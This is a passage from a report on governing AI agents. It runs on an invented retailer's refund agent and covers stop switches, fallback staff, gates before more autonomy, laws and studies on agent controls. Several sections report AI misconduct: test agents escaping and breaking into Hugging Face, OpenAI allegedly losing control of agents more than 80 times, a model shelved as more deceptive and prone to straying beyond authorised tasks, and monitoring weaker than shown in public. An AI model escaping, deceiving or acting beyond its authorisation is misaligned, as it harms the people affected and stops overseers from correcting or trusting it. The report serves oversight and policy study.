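The monitor can stop the agent without asking permission, but only the executive can restore its autonomy. This separation matters because stopping the agent needlessly for an hour delays about 75 small refunds, while restarting it too soon could repeat the whole incident. OpenAI is similarly clarifying who may stop a test and who may approve resuming it.

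Automatic triggers can be abused. Someone who learns about the $6,000 hourly limit could deliberately set it off with a burst of requests, leaving honest customers waiting. The retailer can reduce this risk by limiting how many requests each account may make. It shouldn't raise the hourly limit every time it causes inconvenience, because the limit could eventually become too high to provide any protection.

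**Unfinished work.** At the moment of a pause, the agent may have sent some payments without receiving confirmation, promised refunds to other customers and passed requests to the goodwill agent. If staff simply start again from the list of open requests, they will pay some customers twice. The retailer's procedure could be:

1. Block new payments and cancel any access the refund agent has passed to other agents.
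2. Save the logs and the agent's current configuration before anyone changes them.
3. Compare the payment ledger with the order records to find out who has received money.
4. Give unpaid requests to staff, starting with customers who have waited longest.
5. Contact customers whom the fault affected, including those whose valid requests the agent refused.

**Conditions for restoring autonomy.** Before restoring the agent's autonomy, the retailer needs to know what went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigation. A retailer won't need outside researchers for a misread returns policy, but someone other than the team that built the agent should sign the findings.

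The agent could return to Stage 3 once testers have confirmed the repair, looked for other routes to the same harm, and repeated any earlier tests that the repair has made out of date. It would then repeat the limited release for a week, with few enough refunds for two reviewers to check every one afterwards. If nobody can find the cause, the agent stays at Stage 2. A week without incidents there wouldn't prove that the fault is gone, because staff approvals may be preventing or hiding it.

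### Who does the work when the agent stops?

Withdrawal can be expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its model training, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It says these steps came at significant cost. A retailer that withdraws an agent has a simpler problem, but it may be just as urgent because customers keep sending requests after the agent stops.

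At Stage 3, the retailer's staff decide about 200 larger refunds a day and check 50 small ones. At four minutes per refund, this requires three people working six hours a day. The next table shows what happens if staff suddenly have to handle all 2,000 daily requests.

| Response | Daily work for staff | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 continues | 200 larger refunds and 50 checks, at four minutes each | 3 |
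| Return to Stage 2 | The same, plus 1,800 approvals at one minute each | 8 |
| Full pause | 2,000 decisions at four minutes each | 23 |

The withdrawal rule is weaker if the retailer can't staff the fallback. If it has kept only the three reviewers, they can process 270 requests a day during a full pause, so the backlog grows by 1,730 a day and passes 5,000 on the third day. Managers will then be under pressure to switch the agent back on, whether or not anyone has found the fault.

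Instead of keeping 20 idle employees, the retailer could train people from other customer service teams, arrange temporary help from an outside company, or use the simple software rule that refunds unopened items after a warehouse scan. It could also decide which refunds can wait a week. But it has to make these arrangements before Stage 3, while the people who know the work are still there.

Staff skill is harder to replace than staff time, as Bainbridge's "irony of automation" implies. Staff who remain at Stage 3 mostly see larger cases, and people hired later may never have decided a small refund alone. The returns policy may also have changed several times, with the details recorded only in the agent's instructions. The retailer should keep a current manual for staff and rotate the daily sample of 50 refunds among everyone in the fallback team. That sample is already used to check the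 agent, so the practice adds little work.

The retailer could test the fallback once a quarter by switching the agent off for four hours without warning the staff, since a manual and some practice don't prove that the fallback works. About 300 small refunds would arrive in that time, and staff would need 20 hours to process them, at a cost of around $500 at $25 an hour. Managers would record how long the switch took to stop every payment, whether the goodwill agent continued with work it had already received, how many refunds staff completed, and how many they got wrong.

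Suppose out-of-practice staff wrongly pay 4% of small refunds in these drills. Replacing an agent that wrongly pays 3% with these staff would raise the daily loss from $2,160 to $2,880, before counting wages. The retailer might do better to lower the agent's payment cap, have staff approve only the types of refund it gets wrong, and retrain the staff in the meantime. The retailer should still pause the agent at once for an attack or a data leak, since the harm may grow much faster than any loss from staff mistakes.

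## Are these frameworks binding, and do they work?

The AI RMF does not require the invented retailer to rehearse a shutdown, keep a fallback team or use autonomy gates at all. A voluntary framework can still become legally binding through a contract, a regulator, a statute or a court. There is much less evidence on whether following one prevents harm.

### How voluntary advice acquires force

A contract is the simplest way to bind a vendor. If a retailer's contract requires the vendor to give ten days' notice of any change of model, an unannounced change is a breach and the retailer can claim for its losses. A clause that requires the vendor to "follow the AI RMF" would do little, because the framework lets each organisation choose its own subcategories and risk tolerances.

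Supervisors can apply pressure without making rules, as the OCC does with its framework for bank examiners. The retailer has no such examiner.

A legislature can require companies to use a framework or reward them for using it, and Texas chose to reward them. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, and a company first gets 60 days to correct the violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for each violation that a company can't correct.

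The act protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through testing such as red-teaming. An internal review also qualifies, but only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's summary of the act, describes the protection more broadly, as covering anyone who substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar standard. Under the statute's wording, a retailer that adopted the profile but never looked for violations would gain nothing from the clause, while one that found a violation through its own tests wouldn't need to follow a framework to qualify.

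The profile is also an odd measure of whether an agent is under control, since none of its actions address an agent's permissions. But the attorney general can look beyond the profile. After a consumer complaint, Texas law allows the attorney general to demand a deployer's performance metrics, the system's known limitations, and a description of how the deployer monitors and oversees the system. The retailer's evidence file for Stage 3 would contain most of this information.

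Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required risk management programmes aligned with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The state repealed the act in May 2026, a month before it was due to take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duties on risk management and impact assessment. It instead gives consumers notices, explanations and a chance to ask for human review.

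The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when automated technology will materially influence such a decision, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and keep records for three years. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

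A refund for a pair of headphones is probably outside this law, but its definition of "meaningful human review" is useful to any deployer. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not default to that output. An employee who approves a refund in eight seconds without opening the order would fail that standard. The law requires this review only for appeals after an adverse outcome, and only as far as is commercially reasonable, so it doesn't require anyone to approve decisions in advance.

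The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers, but an amending regulation has postponed the most demanding ones, which apply to high-risk systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Article 26 will then require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but a refund agent probably isn't.

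Deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, whatever the level of risk. If the retailer used its agent in the EU, it would have to train the people who approve refunds and monitor payments.

US federal agencies have less freedom than American companies. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to test AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and appeals. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using systems that fell short, unless their chief AI officer granted a written waiver. These requirements may have been amended since.

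Most US laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, bind the companies that develop them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A retailer that buys an agent built on such a model can read what the developer publishes but has no duties under these laws.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Does it apply to the refund agent? |
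|---|---|---|---|
| Texas H.B. 149 | Developers and deployers | In force | Only if the retailer breaks one of its bans |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of systems that influence important decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, staff literacy | Suppliers and deployers | In force | Yes, if the retailer uses it in the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and deployers | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not |
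| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Issued in April 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | In force; starts on 1 January 2027 | No |

The retailer could therefore move its agent to Stage 3 without any testing and probably break none of these rules, unless it operates in the EU and has not trained its staff. Ordinary consumer, privacy and contract law would still apply.

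### Courts and foreseeable harm

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable harm. A voluntary framework can serve as evidence of what reasonable care is. Suppose the retailer raised its agent's cap to $500 without new tests, and a fraudster then used the agent to empty customers' store accounts. The customers' lawyer could point out that NIST, IMDA and six security agencies had all recommended testing an agent before expanding its powers.

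The retailer could use the same documents in its defence if it had followed them. Goodwin expects businesses to rely on governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, although Colorado has removed its requirement for risk programmes (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Even if the retailer had followed a framework, a court could still find that it chose a careless tolerance or ignored its own alarms.

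Courts are starting to receive such cases against AI developers. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that includes a negligence claim over ChatGPT. California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns agents. It follows the Hugging Face incident and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes these claims. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered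 changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The allegation about internal policies matters to any organisation that writes gates. The retailer's $900 daily limit is evidence of care if staff return the agent to Stage 2 when losses exceed it. If they see losses of $2,000 a day and carry on, the same document shows that the retailer knew the losses were unacceptable. Writing nothing down would still be a mistake, because published guidance already makes many of these harms foreseeable, and a company without records would struggle to prove that it had taken care.

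Public promises also create risk. California argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled the public. A retailer that tells customers "a person checks every refund" should correct that statement before Stage 3 starts.

### What organisations have in place

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) cite industry surveys in which only about one in five enterprises has a mature governance model for autonomous agents. They take the figure from another paper and give no sample size, sponsor or definition of "mature", so it is a rough indication at best. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) reach a similar judgement about American critical infrastructure, finding that AI adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

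Telukunta and colleagues also carried out three studies using public records. They divide the control of agents into four layers and ask how often each layer contributes to failures, how many commercial tools cover it, and how well companies' published accounts show it in use. The table's refund-agent examples are invented. The scores in the last column run from 0 to 1.

| Layer | Example for the refund agent | Failures involving it | Tools that fully cover it | Average score of deployments |
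|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The $100 cap | 85% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Groups of agents | A joint limit for the refund and goodwill agents | 27% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Human supervision | Approvals and alarms | 69% | 36% | 0.23 |
| Operations | Logs and gradual rollouts | 79% | 41% | 0.24 |

The first study covers 62 documented failures of AI agents. Thirty-five came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and nearly all the rest came from reports by vendors and researchers. A language model assigned each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it and listed any other layers involved. The lead author settled disagreements between rounds of coding. In 52 cases, controls on the individual agent could have stopped the failure, but 51 of the 62 cases (82%) involved more than one layer.

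That second figure is the paper's main argument against relying on one type of control, but hindsight may inflate it. Almost any failure can also count as a monitoring failure, since somebody could have noticed it sooner. The coding was also less stable than it first appeared. Two versions of the prompt, given to the same model, produced an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the researchers gave the original prompt to another company's model, agreement fell to 0.64. Resolving those differences initially added 13 failures the first model had left out, a large number in a collection of 62.

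The record of failures doesn't show the acceleration that Telukunta and colleagues describe. It contains 37 failures from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 19 a year. Reports often appear late, so the true number for 2026 may be much higher.

In the second study, researchers compared the public documentation of 22 tools with the four layers. No tool fully covered interactions among agents, and only three covered them partly. Products that filter an agent's inputs and actions covered single agents best, while products that record and evaluate behaviour covered operations best. A company that buys one of each may still have little human supervision and almost no monitoring of its agents as a group. The study measures what vendors document, not how well the tools work. Deployers can also build their own controls, such as the retailer's joint limit.

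The third study used case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements to score 35 companies' deployments. All 35 scored at the lowest of five maturity levels, and none showed any control over interactions among agents. These results may understate the controls companies have, because the researchers scored a control as absent whenever a company hadn't published evidence of it. For example, if the retailer had a joint limit for its two agents but never wrote about it, it would score zero for that layer.

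The scoring formula gives 60% of the weight to the weakest layer and 40% to the average of all four. A company that scored 0.75 on three layers and zero on the fourth would get 0.225 and stay in the lowest level, which ends at 0.25. But the weighting made no difference to the level of 28 of the 35 deployments. They scored 0.25 on three layers and zero on the other, so a plain average of 0.19 would also have put them in the lowest level.

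Telukunta and colleagues found no controls over interactions among agents in 35 deployments, and they conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 8.6% of similar deployments have any. This is the rule of three again (3 ÷ 35), and as with a clean refund record checked by inattentive reviewers, the count of zero may reflect missed cases. If companies write publicly about only one in five such controls, the upper limit rises to about 43%. The sample also wasn't random, since it contains only companies that chose to describe their agents.

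The researchers reported that two of their predictions failed. They had expected more failures to start with supervision or with groups of agents, and human supervision to be the weakest layer in practice. The studies are useful as a list of places to look for missing controls, but they are poor evidence of how common those controls are.

### Do frameworks prevent incidents?

Telukunta and colleagues mention one direct link between a framework and fewer incidents. An earlier maturity model, based on the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, came with simulations in which more mature organisations had fewer risk incidents. A simulation's results follow from its assumptions. If its designers assume that human approval stops most bad actions, the simulated organisations with human approval will have fewer incidents, whether or not real employees read the requests they approve.

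The three CASE studies can't supply the missing evidence. The first contains only failures, so it can't show whether companies with better controls had fewer of them. The third scores companies' controls but doesn't count their incidents.

A convincing comparison of agents with and without gates would need a large sample. Suppose one agent in 20 causes a serious incident each year without gates, and gates halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 agents with gates and 900 without, all observed for a year. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and report incidents honestly.

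Even then, the result could mislead in either direction. Careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework, and they might have had fewer incidents anyway, so the framework could look more effective than it is. They are also more likely to notice their incidents. A retailer that checks 50 refunds a day will find a few wrong payments every week, while a competitor that checks none may report in good faith that it made none. A simple comparison of reported incidents could then make the framework appear to cause errors that it helped the retailer find.

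The evidence is better for individual controls than for the AI RMF as a whole. Pan and Hou's gateway sharply reduced unreviewed high-risk operations in a test on real tasks, and anyone can verify that a payment system rejects a $101 refund. Telukunta and colleagues report that on platforms they have run, override switches, rollback and automatic cut-offs kept their value only when staff practised using them. They give no figures, but their experience fits the case for quarterly shutdown drills. A deployer can be reasonably confident in a gate made of tested controls without knowing whether adopting the whole AI RMF would lower its incident rate.

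A large deployer could also run its own experiment. If the retailer had 40 regional service centres, it could choose 20 at random to move to Stage 3 a month before the others, and have the same independent team check a sample of refunds from all 40. Random selection would keep careful centres from skewing the comparison, and checking every centre the same way would ensure that those that notice more errors do not look worse for it. The experiment would measure what happens when the agent pays refunds on its own, though it would provide little evidence about rare attacks.

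### Two gates at AI developers

Two decisions by AI companies give some idea of how gates work under commercial pressure. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

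This is good evidence that a company's own gate can stop a valuable product. It can't show how much harm the decision prevented, because the model never reached customers. OpenAI also chose the tests and the standards, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the gate was strict or the model was unusually bad.

Where a gate is placed matters as well as how strict it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models during testing, before any decision about release, so a gate at release couldn't have stopped them. For the retailer, the equivalent mistake would be to put a strict gate before Stage 3 but give a test copy of the agent a working payment key.

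In the other case, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low, and METR, an outside organisation, reviewed that claim in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

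A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited capability may stop being true with the next model, even if nobody weakens a safeguard. An internal gate that records only "low risk: approved" would hide this dependence. Similarly, the refund agent could pass Stage 3 because the payment system caps each refund at $100. Its low losses would then be good evidence that the cap works, but weak evidence that the agent would handle $500 refunds well. The executive's memo should therefore explain why the risk is low.

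Both cases involve developers of very capable models. These developers have far more staff and public scrutiny than an ordinary deployer, so neither case measures the effect of gates in general.

### Flexible gates or independent checks?

Supporters of voluntary gates can point to problems with the binding alternatives. Critics found Colorado's first act too complex and burdensome, and the state repealed it before it had protected anyone. The EU delayed its high-risk duties partly to give its standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply. Agents and their tools change within months, and a retailer that sets its own criteria can add a test for a new kind of fraud within a week, without waiting for a legislature.

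Cost is another argument for flexibility. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outside audit costs $50,000. The retailer's expected losses at Stage 3 are $720 a day, or about $263,000 a year, so the audit pays for itself if it helps cut wrong payments by a fifth. For a shop with a tenth of the volume, the audit would cost almost twice as much as a year of the agent's mistakes.

But a company that sets its own tolerance, chooses its own tests and judges its own results can fail at every step without noticing. Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that are hard for a company to see in its own reasoning. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found that the reasons for it were weaker than they looked. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI had suitable policies and didn't follow them, and better-written policies alone would not have fixed that.

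The value of an independent check depends on the reviewer's access and authority. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, doesn't show the retailer's customers whether the agent wrongly pays 1% or 3% of refunds. An auditor who sees only documents the company selected may miss the kind of withheld examples that changed METR's view. Outside reviewers can also depend on the company for access and resources, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

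Some legislatures are moving towards mandatory checks on the largest AI developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. The law won't cover companies that only deploy agents built on those developers' models.

The strongest reason to require an outside check on deployers is that someone else would suffer the harm. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank whose AI sends a customer an unneeded fraud alert with a utility whose AI-enabled control system cuts off the power. An outside assessor should be able to delay the utility's launch, while a flexible internal gate is easier to defend for an agent that issues small refunds.

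Even there, an internal auditor from outside the product team should test the controls and report directly to the executive who decides. Customers bear more of the risk from leaked data and wrongly refused refunds, so the retailer has the best reason to pay for an outside opinion on those parts of the gate.
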